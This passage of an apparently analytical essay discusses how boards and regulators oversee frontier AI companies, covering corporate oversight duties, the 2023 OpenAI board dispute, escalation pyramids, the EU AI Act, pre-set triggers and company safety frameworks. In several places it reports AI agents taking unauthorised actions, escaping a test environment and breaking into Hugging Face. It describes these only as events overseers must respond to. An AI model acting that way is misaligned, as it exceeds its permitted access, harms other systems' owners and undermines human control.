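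- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring warnings.

Both require bad faith. As Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains, a shareholder must show that directors knowingly failed to act, not just that they were negligent. But a company's charter can protect directors from paying damages only for carelessness, not for a breach of this duty.

The best-known modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 a listeria outbreak traced to its plants killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its plants and ran so short of cash that it took a private investment that diluted existing shareholders, one of whom sued. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, he alleged that the board had no food-safety committee or regular process for receiving food-safety reports,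 and that its minutes showed no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The directors replied that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits, and that managers kept the board informed about operations. A lower court dismissed the suit.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Atkins and Lockwood (2019), in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, quote Chief Justice Leo Strine's view that directors have "great discretion" over how to monitor a company but must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable system at board level. Food safety was critical to a company that sold only ice cream, so the alleged lack of any such effort supported an inference of bad faith. The court was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, so it took the shareholder's allegations as true. Atkins and Lockwood do not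 think the decision changed the law.

The court also considered whether one director, W. J. Rankin, could decide impartially whether to sue members of the family that had founded Blue Bell. Rankin had once opposed the chief executive, a family member, over whether one person should be both chief executive and chair. The court still found reason to doubt his independence, because he owed his long career to the family, which had led a fund-raising campaign that put his name on a college building. This bears on quiet influence, since a director who disagrees with a chief executive on some matters may still be too close to him to take the most serious step against him.

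It is unclear how far the reasoning in *Marchand* extends to AI. Stanford Law School says courts could plausibly treat safety and controllability the same way at companies that depend on self-improving AI, but notes that none has yet done so. Hackers used the software company SolarWinds to get into thousands of its customers' systems, but the courts rejected a similar claim against its directors because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. A claim would be stronger if directors had ignored warnings or let the company break a law, such as the one in California that now requires developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

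In the earlier example, the director's board already knows that the model took unauthorised actions. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* advises that directors cannot remain passive once a material risk has surfaced. The board would need to discuss the test results, ask what managers were doing about them and follow up. It could then order more tests, accept the fixes or block the release. A court would probably respect any of these decisions if the board made it carefully and honestly.

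The law gives directors little reason to fear the consequences of a careful decision to intervene, but the duty of oversight seldom compels a particular intervention, because it concerns the effort directors make and enforcement comes late. Shareholders normally sue on the company's behalf after it has suffered a loss. People outside the company whom a model has harmed can't bring such a claim, and a court won't use one to decide whether next week's release is safe. Few claims get far. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, an $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers, which went to trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first of its kind against a public company director to reach that stage, and the parties settled on the second day.

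### Nonprofit and public benefit directors

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general usually enforces those duties. This mattered in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said an OpenAI lawyer told her that the decision might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once. She replied that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission" of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

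The directors of an ordinary company could hardly say that, but a nonprofit's directors arguably could, since they may have to give up a valuable asset if keeping it would defeat the nonprofit's purpose. They would still have to explain why humanity would be better off if the staff and technology went elsewhere. In the end the board let Altman return instead of allowing the company to dissolve. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus takes this as a sign that the board's members did want to preserve the company.

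Delaware's statute protects the directors of a public benefit corporation when they weigh profit against purpose, as long as they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. The only people who can sue over the balance they strike are shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. The form therefore lets directors order a stop that loses money but almost never forces them to. OpenAI Group's directors have a stricter duty. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted its restructuring in 2025, they must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

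### What two former directors concluded

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Transformer). They wrote that Altman's conduct over a long period had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024). They stood by the dismissal, and saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs. They wanted governments to do more to regulate AI companies.

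Toner gave more detail in a podcast that week, as *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports. She said the board learned about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said Altman had an innocent explanation for each episode, so the directors took years to conclude that they couldn't believe what he told them. If her account is right, it helps explain why overseers wait too long. When evidence comes in small pieces, there may never be a day when acting is obviously right.

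Two of their successors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine four days later. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (Business Insider, 2024) reports that, according to the review, worries about safety, security or the speed of OpenAI's work had not led to Altman's dismissal. Taylor and Summers added that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they also mentioned the board's new safety committee and agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

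In their reply, Taylor and Summers largely leave unanswered Toner's main complaint, that Altman misled the board. The findings they cited dealt with product safety, the pace of development, finances and statements to investors, customers and business partners, and their own experience of him began after the events in dispute. But the reviewers had access to far more evidence than the public has seen, and Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI has published only a summary of the review. According to that summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, which left the choice to them, as company law usually does.

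Toner and McCauley acted decisively as board members, lost, and concluded that a company's own board was not enough. Their experience is a better argument for giving power to overseers whom the company can't remove than for boards acting decisively. Their successors on the board agreed with them at least on the need for regulation.

### Powers that nobody has used

Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply a stricter standard to both boards and outside overseers. Their preprint's abstract says that a person in control of an action must be able to stop it in time, be able to reverse it, and have "something to lose" by not stopping it. That would change the usual incentives, under which an overseer risks more by acting than by staying silent.

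They regard a power to stop that has never been used or tested as only "a claim, not a fact", so they want laboratories to say publicly who holds each such power, since when, and whether anyone has used or tested it. They would prefer an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. One of their examples is Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank but never used the strongest. They disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so those three have an interest in laboratories adopting it.

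Some deterrents do work without anyone using them. A "poison pill" lets a company's other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a hostile bidder acquires more than a set stake, which makes the bidder's stake much less valuable. Bidders have almost never triggered one, yet pills have discouraged takeovers since the 1980s. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld them in 1985, and any bidder can work out what it would lose by triggering one.

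But the early history of the pill supports Rosenbacke and colleagues. The first versions took effect only if the bidder merged with the target company. In 1985 the financier James Goldsmith bought control of the paper company Crown Zellerbach without a merger, so its pill failed to stop him. Lawyers then designed a version that didn't depend on a merger. Few people had reason to notice the flaw until someone challenged the pill.

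Their claim is therefore too strong for a power whose effects are automatic and easy to predict. It is more convincing for a board's power to block a release, which depends on whether the directors persist under pressure and whether staff and investors go along with them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could test part of this power by ordering a short delay to a minor release while an outside evaluator watched. The test would show whether managers obey and whether engineers can halt the release in time. It would show much less about whether the committee would persist in delaying a product worth billions of dollars.

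## The case for escalating by steps

An overseer has many options between a private word with the chief executive and a vote to dismiss him. People who favour escalating by steps think she should work through them starting with the mildest, and go back to persuasion when the company's conduct improves. She doesn't need to decide at the start whether the company's leaders deserve her trust, because their response to each step will help her judge.

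The idea of escalating by steps comes from research on how governments regulate business. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) took up a long argument over whether companies obey the law only when they fear punishment or respond better to gentle persuasion. In studies of nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, Braithwaite had found that some managers made costly improvements even where nobody ever prosecuted, some cared only about profit, and many were conscientious at some times and greedy at others. Regulators who open with threats offend conscientious managers and teach an industry to fight back in court, while those who never go beyond persuasion let the others cheat.

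Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators should cooperate with a company until it cheats, punish it when it does, and forgive it when it reforms. They cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the 5% faced a believable threat of punishment. These proportions are less reassuring in an industry with only a few leading companies, where a single evader could do most of the damage.

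### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the bottom. Their example, which might suit workplace safety or pollution, has six levels:

1. Persuasion. An inspector explains what is wrong and asks the company to fix it.
2. A warning letter, which puts the demand on record.
3. A civil fine.
4. A criminal prosecution.
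5. A temporary shutdown of the plant or suspension of the company's licence.
6. Permanent loss of the licence.

The top level is there mainly to make the lower ones work. A manager takes a warning letter seriously if a fine could follow, and he is less tempted to pay the fine and carry on if he might then lose his licence. Rising penalties also discourage stalling. Without them, a company gains by drawing out negotiations, because it delays the cost of complying and may win concessions.

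A severe sanction doesn't work well by itself, however. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can't credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach. Anthropic's trust has a similar problem. It can replace directors, but it has no milder way to delay a release, and the company's leaders may reasonably doubt that it would remove directors over one disputed test. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed, because its Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release without removing anyone from the board.

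In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, such as the power to take over a bank. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and suggested that they could regulate gently because of what they could do if provoked. They acknowledged that the study could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. It therefore can't rule out that some held back because industry had captured them.

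### The game behind the pyramid

Tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. The political scientist John Scholz applied it to regulation in 1984, and Ayres and Braithwaite built on his work. In Scholz's example, a factory that emits sulphur can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them, and the regulator can be flexible about details or strictly enforce every rule. The table gives the factory's costs and the pollution removed in each round.

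| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | $2 million; 100 tons removed | $4 million; 125 tons removed |
| Factory evades | $1 million; 50 tons removed | $3 million; 75 tons removed |

In a single round, the factory saves money by evading and the regulator removes more pollution by being strict, regardless of what the other does. They end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

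Now suppose the factory and the regulator meet ten times and the regulator plays tit for tat. If the factory always complies, it pays $20 million. If it always evades, it pays $1 million in the first round and $3 million in each of the other nine, or $28 million. If it evades once and then reforms, it pays $1 million, then $4 million while the regulator is still strict, then $2 million in each of the last eight, or $21 million. Always complying is cheapest, unless the factory knows which round is the last and evades in that one.

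Forgiveness matters as much as punishment here. If the regulator stayed strict forever after one offence, complying would cost the factory $4 million a round and evading would cost $3 million, so it would have no reason to reform.

The result depends on there being enough rounds. If neither side knows when their dealings will end, with these costs the factory does better by complying only if the chance of another round, *q*, is more than one half. That assumes the regulator notices every evasion. If the chance of noticing one is *p*, complying is better only if *p* × *q* > ½. With a 90% chance of another round, the regulator must catch more than about 56% of evasions. OpenAI's own engineers took about two months to understand the traffic from their agents, so an outsider could easily fall short of that.

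The example also assumes that the regulator can recover from being cheated, as it does after losing 50 tons of pollution control in the first round. The factory must also believe that the regulator will become strict, which is hard to achieve if courts or politicians might prevent that.

The Australian study found that agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in one industry and the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies. Most overseers of frontier AI work in much the same way. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions also favour capture and corruption, so they wanted to give a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. An AI safety group could play this part, provided it didn't depend on the company for its access.

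### What the tests found

Researchers have had trouble testing the theory, partly because regulators seldom follow it. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how Australian businesses perceived a regulator's reactions and their own counter-reactions during investigations. They tested a tit-for-tat version of the theory and a version that drew on restorative justice, which puts more weight on respectful treatment and repairing harm.

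They found little evidence that tit for tat was happening at all. Where it did happen, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved companies' behaviour, but not their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that the restorative version improved attitudes without improving behaviour.

Companies' perceptions may be unreliable, since a manager whose firm has just been fined may not remember the regulator as fair. The study also could not show that tit for tat fails when regulators use it consistently. But it suggests that moving up and down the pyramid is harder than the theory implies. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, warns that officials who lack training or guidance may apply the strategy inconsistently or show favouritism. In the factory example, either problem would make it harder for a company to learn that reform benefits it.

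Other work by the same researchers is more encouraging. They surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses for *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* and studied the effects of enforcement by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen report that fear of this regulator had some influence on how businesses managed compliance. Seeing it as both strong and fair also improved businesses' attitudes, but only a minority saw it as responsive.

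Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (2017) describes a quasi-experiment where officials worked closely with businesses that had evaded sales tax and held off harsher penalties as long as the businesses cooperated. Enforcement improved, as the title indicates. But when the US Environmental Protection Agency tried different messages on building contractors who were supposed to certify their lead-paint precautions, a punitive message raised compliance most, even though the agency added no resources for enforcement.

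These studies support being firm and fair more strongly than they support any particular sequence of steps. They also concern ordinary offences that regulators see often. An overseer of AI companies deals with a few powerful organisations and may have little experience of the kind of fault she finds.

### The steps in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission a series of powers over general-purpose models that resembles the pyramid. The Commission exercises these powers mainly through its AI Office.

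- **Article 91** lets the Commission request documents and information. Each request must explain its purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
- **Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause harm on a large scale.
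- **Article 93** lets the Commission require a company to meet its obligations or reduce a serious risk. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also negotiate first and make the company's promises binding.
- **Article 101** allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The articles are only roughly in order of severity. The Commission can use fines to back up its demands at lower levels, and a recall could cost a company more than any fine. A company might accept a fine of three per cent of annual turnover, about eleven days' sales, to stay ahead of a competitor, but losing the European market would be much harder to accept.

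The Commission began informally. Just before its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on their agents' attacks before making the attacks public, and that they would see whether to "follow up more formally" (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Sending formal requests to companies that had not responded to an informal approach was close to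 what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

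The European Commission may soon take the next step and open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say it plans to do so, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, four months after its powers began, the Commission was not publicly known to have evaluated a frontier model under Article 92, restricted one or fined its developer.

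That could be sensible patience, since both companies are answering. Uuk reports that an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, calls for the Commission to be ready to use the "full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market, and to have more capacity to check companies' claims. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself. Without them, it would have to rely heavily on the companies' own evidence when deciding whether to escalate.

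It is less clear whether the Commission can use its upper steps in this case. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts some research, and the attacks happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies must also consider whether the Commission would risk a dispute with President Trump, who accuses the EU of targeting American firms. But in July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different digital law, so the companies have some reason to take the threat seriously.

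Other public bodies can also escalate. California's attorney general, for example, reached an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 and then filed a lawsuit in 2026.

### Steps for a board

A board can make its own sequence from powers it already has. Suppose the director in the earlier example persuades her colleagues to respond in stages to the model's unauthorised actions. They could take these steps:

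1. **Written questions.** She asks managers what the model did, how they know the fixes work and who disagrees. She sets a deadline. She doesn't need a vote to ask, and the answers go on record.
2. **An outside review.** The board hires an evaluator who reports to the directors and can compare the managers' answers with the test logs.
3. **Conditions on the release.** The company may ship the model, but only to a small group of customers, for example, or without the ability to act online unless a person approves.
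4. **A delay.** The board postpones the release to a fixed date and says which test results would end the delay early.
5. **Limits on an executive's authority.** The board reserves certain decisions for itself, such as whether to test agents with internet access, or gives the head of safety the right to halt a test.
6. **Dismissal**, the step to which OpenAI's board went directly in 2023.

A board member who escalates by steps can win votes along the way. A colleague who would never vote to dismiss the chief executive may agree to an outside review, and its findings may persuade him to support a delay. If the chief executive refuses a modest condition without a good reason, the board learns something from that too. And if an early step works, the board avoids the risk that staff and investors would reject a later one.

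The board must be as willing to de-escalate as to escalate. If the model passes its tests and the directors then add new conditions, the chief executive will have little reason to cooperate next time, just as the factory has little reason to pay $4 million to comply with a regulator who never relents.

But a chief executive, unlike a factory owner facing an inspector, may be able to get a director removed. Each step gives him reason to expect a stronger one, and time to organise against the director. This matters little while the board is asking questions, but much more once it limits his authority. Before taking that step, the directors should know whether they have the votes to dismiss him and who would replace him.

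Escalating by steps can also become a way to put off a decision, because an overseer who dreads a confrontation can always send another letter first. Setting a deadline for each step makes delay harder, but she still has to act when the deadline passes.

### When there is no second round

Escalation is weakest against a single, fast catastrophe. Tit for tat punishes a company after it has cheated, but the first offence could be the catastrophe. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails when a company cares only about profit and will deal with the regulator only once. In Scholz's example, the factory would save $1 million by evading, and the regulator would have no later chance to respond.

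Defenders of escalation can reply that smaller failures often come before large ones. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but it killed no one and gave overseers grounds to demand changes before something worse happened. This is a good reason to respond firmly to near misses, but doing so offers no protection if a more capable model fails in a way nobody has seen before, or if overseers misread the warning.

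A near deadline and the risk of permanent harm can change where an overseer should start. If each of the board's six steps takes two weeks, and the model ships in two weeks, the outside review will begin on release day. The director would do better to seek a short delay first and ask her questions while it lasts. A delay is more confrontational than a letter, but the board can lift it at any time, whereas it may be unable to undo a release. When the possible harm is permanent, it makes sense to start with a step that keeps the outcome reversible, even if that step causes more offence.

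A more thorough solution is to make the company prove that a product is safe before it goes on sale, as drug regulators do. Stalling then delays the company's own sales, and the regulator can ask several rounds of questions before the public is exposed. The AI Act only partly does this. The Commission can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but companies don't have to wait for its approval.

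Even mandatory approval would miss harm that occurs before a release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, when there was no launch to delay. If something similar happened faster and did permanent damage, an overseer who began with written questions would be too late. The people running the test would need to know beforehand what should make them stop it, and have the authority to stop it without asking the overseer.

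## The case for fixing the trigger in advance

A pre-set trigger specifies when an overseer or company must act. For a test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped, the rule might be that the engineer on duty shuts everything down if an agent reaches an outside network. She doesn't have to work out what the agent was doing, find a director to ask, or worry that her managers will blame her if the shutdown wastes a week.

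People who favour triggers think overseers left to their own discretion will give in to pressure. On the day of the decision, everyone can see who would lose from stopping and how much, while the harm from carrying on is only a possibility. A year earlier, nobody knows whose product the rule will delay, so people can agree to a rule that some of them would later fight.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a related argument about governments in 1977. A government may announce that it won't build flood defences for anyone who settles on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, protecting them is the sensible choice, and people who foresee this build anyway. A government that decides each case on its merits therefore ends up with more houses in danger than one that can't break its own rule. Similarly, a company might spend so much on a model before the final tests that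 its overseers find it unreasonable to stop the release.

### What a trigger needs

The director in the earlier example wrote down a private limit. To turn it into a trigger that binds the company, she would need four things:

- **A measurable condition.** In the last week before release, testers find unauthorised actions in more than one run in 1,000.
- **A stated action.** The company postpones the release by four weeks.
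- **Someone bound to take it.** The head of safety gives the order and needs nobody's approval.
- **A cost for not taking it.** If the release goes ahead anyway, the company must tell its regulator within two days who decided this and why.

Few AI companies' published rules have all four. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many thresholds relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, but what counts as a breach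 is uncertain, and the sum is small for a company with billions in revenue.

The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement and measure what companies wrote down rather than what they do. A company with a vague framework might still stop a dangerous release, but it would be using the discretion that a trigger is meant to replace.

### How forbearance let the savings and loan crisis grow

The classic evidence against discretion comes from American savings and loan institutions, which took deposits and lent the money as long-term, mostly fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, they had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, reports in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* that by the end of 1982, 415 of them, with assets of $220 billion, were insolvent, not counting intangible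 assets.

A different agency, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, supervised these institutions and ran their insurance fund. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent ones in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund had only $6.3 billion. Many officials believed the insolvencies existed only "on paper" and would disappear when interest rates fell, and the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem. So the Board let the institutions stay open.

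To do this, it relaxed its own rules. It had required institutions to hold capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, equal to 5% of insured deposits. It cut the requirement to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. It also changed what counted as capital. Suppose a healthy institution took over a failed one that owed savers $100,000 but had mortgages worth only $80,000. The buyer could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill, and from 1982 could take up to 40 years to write it off. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's reported capital.

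Interest rates did fall, and many institutions recovered. But gambling made sense for the owners of insolvent institutions, because they had little left to lose and savers with insured deposits had no reason to withdraw them. The industry grew by 56% in three years, and the fastest-growing institutions put much of the money into risky property loans. When the Board tried to crack down in 1984, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress fought it. The Board's own relaxed accounting rules also held it back, because it had to wait until an institution was insolvent under them. The final cost was about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion.

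The difference between $25 billion and $160 billion overstates the cost of waiting, because fraud, deregulation and a property slump added to the losses. A rule requiring closure would also have achieved little without money to repay savers. Forbearance was not always ruinous. The FDIC also gave some struggling savings banks more time, but it controlled others tightly and lost far less. The FDIC is describing its own success, but the comparison is still useful. Waiting did the most damage where supervisors let failing institutions expand.

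### Prompt corrective action

Supervisors of ordinary banks had also been slow to act. In 1991 GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37. GAO blamed regulators' wide discretion combined with their cooperative philosophy, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their most forceful powers. *Bank Supervision* called for a "tripwire system" that would tie prompt and forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

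Congress passed a law that year that forced regulators to intervene earlier in weak banks. It generally rejected the alternative of reducing deposit insurance to give savers more reason to avoid those banks, as the Cleveland Federal Reserve's Economic Commentary (1992) explained. The resulting system, called prompt corrective action, uses three capital ratios to put each bank into one of five categories. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) gives the limits that applied during the financial crisis. Two of the ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and the third, the leverage ratio, compares it with average total assets. Tier 1 capital is mainly the owners' equity.

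| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

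A bank has to pass all three tests to reach either of the top two categories. A bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalised because of the last figure. It must produce a plan to restore its capital, and regulators must impose stricter measures if its capital keeps falling. Regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. They can make an exception only if the bank's main regulator and the FDIC both agree and write down why another course would cost the insurance fund less.

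The system had its first hard test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had closed with little or no loss to the fund, and 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without entering the process. Relative to their assets, the banks that went through the process before failing cost the fund about as much as those that didn't. *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that average loss rates were higher than before the system existed.

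The main fault was that capital is a late signal. A bank's loans usually go bad first, and its capital falls only when it recognises the losses. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. GAO found that other measures, such as loan quality and ready cash, were important predictors of failure. Regulators had kept more than 80% of the failed banks on a watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or the mandatory steps began.

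The trigger may still have been useful. The crisis was unusually severe, so its loss rates are hard to compare with earlier ones. The 569 also leave out banks that raised capital to stay out of the bottom categories, and regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to do so. But the trigger did not achieve its main goal of preventing losses, and most of the experts GAO surveyed wanted to change it. Their preferred options included higher capital limits and an additional trigger based on something other than capital.

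### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have a simpler trigger. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people set the level for halting trade while they were calm, so nobody has to choose it in a panic. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule took effect four times in March 2020. The trigger works largely because everyone can see the index and a 15-minute pause does little harm.

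Even so, the exchanges had to revise their limits. They first set the limits in points, and by October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day. They switched to percentages, with the first halt at 10%, but in May 2010 prices fell about 9% and partly recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. China had a worse experience in January 2016, when the authorities introduced halts at 5% and 7% and suspended them within a week. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, so a trigger that people can anticipate may bring about the event it was meant to contain.

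### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first set of triggers for frontier AI in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required a matching set of safeguards for any model that reached a given level of dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outpace its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

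The policy led Anthropic to build filters that block dangerous requests and answers, which it put into force in May 2025 to meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons. But the policy always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

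Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter safeguards are in the second group. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which are not binding. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

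- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that the risk was high but made it hard to argue that it was low. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
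- One company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. The research organisation RAND describes the strongest level of protection against theft of a model's weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

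Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now regarded all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. In an online discussion of the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. The post itself accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

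Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. But they worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will use the change as an excuse. They argue that if the problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

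### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's triggers are in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do harm before release. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified what safeguards would be enough. The company's leaders make these decisions on the advice of an internal group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

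On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra the first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to selected customers. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

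The trigger therefore changed how OpenAI handled the model but did not prevent its release. This fits the framework's aim, which is to make release depend on safeguards rather than forbid it. But OpenAI decided both when Astra had reached the level and whether the safeguards were good enough. When a company makes both decisions, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has met its own condition or waived it.

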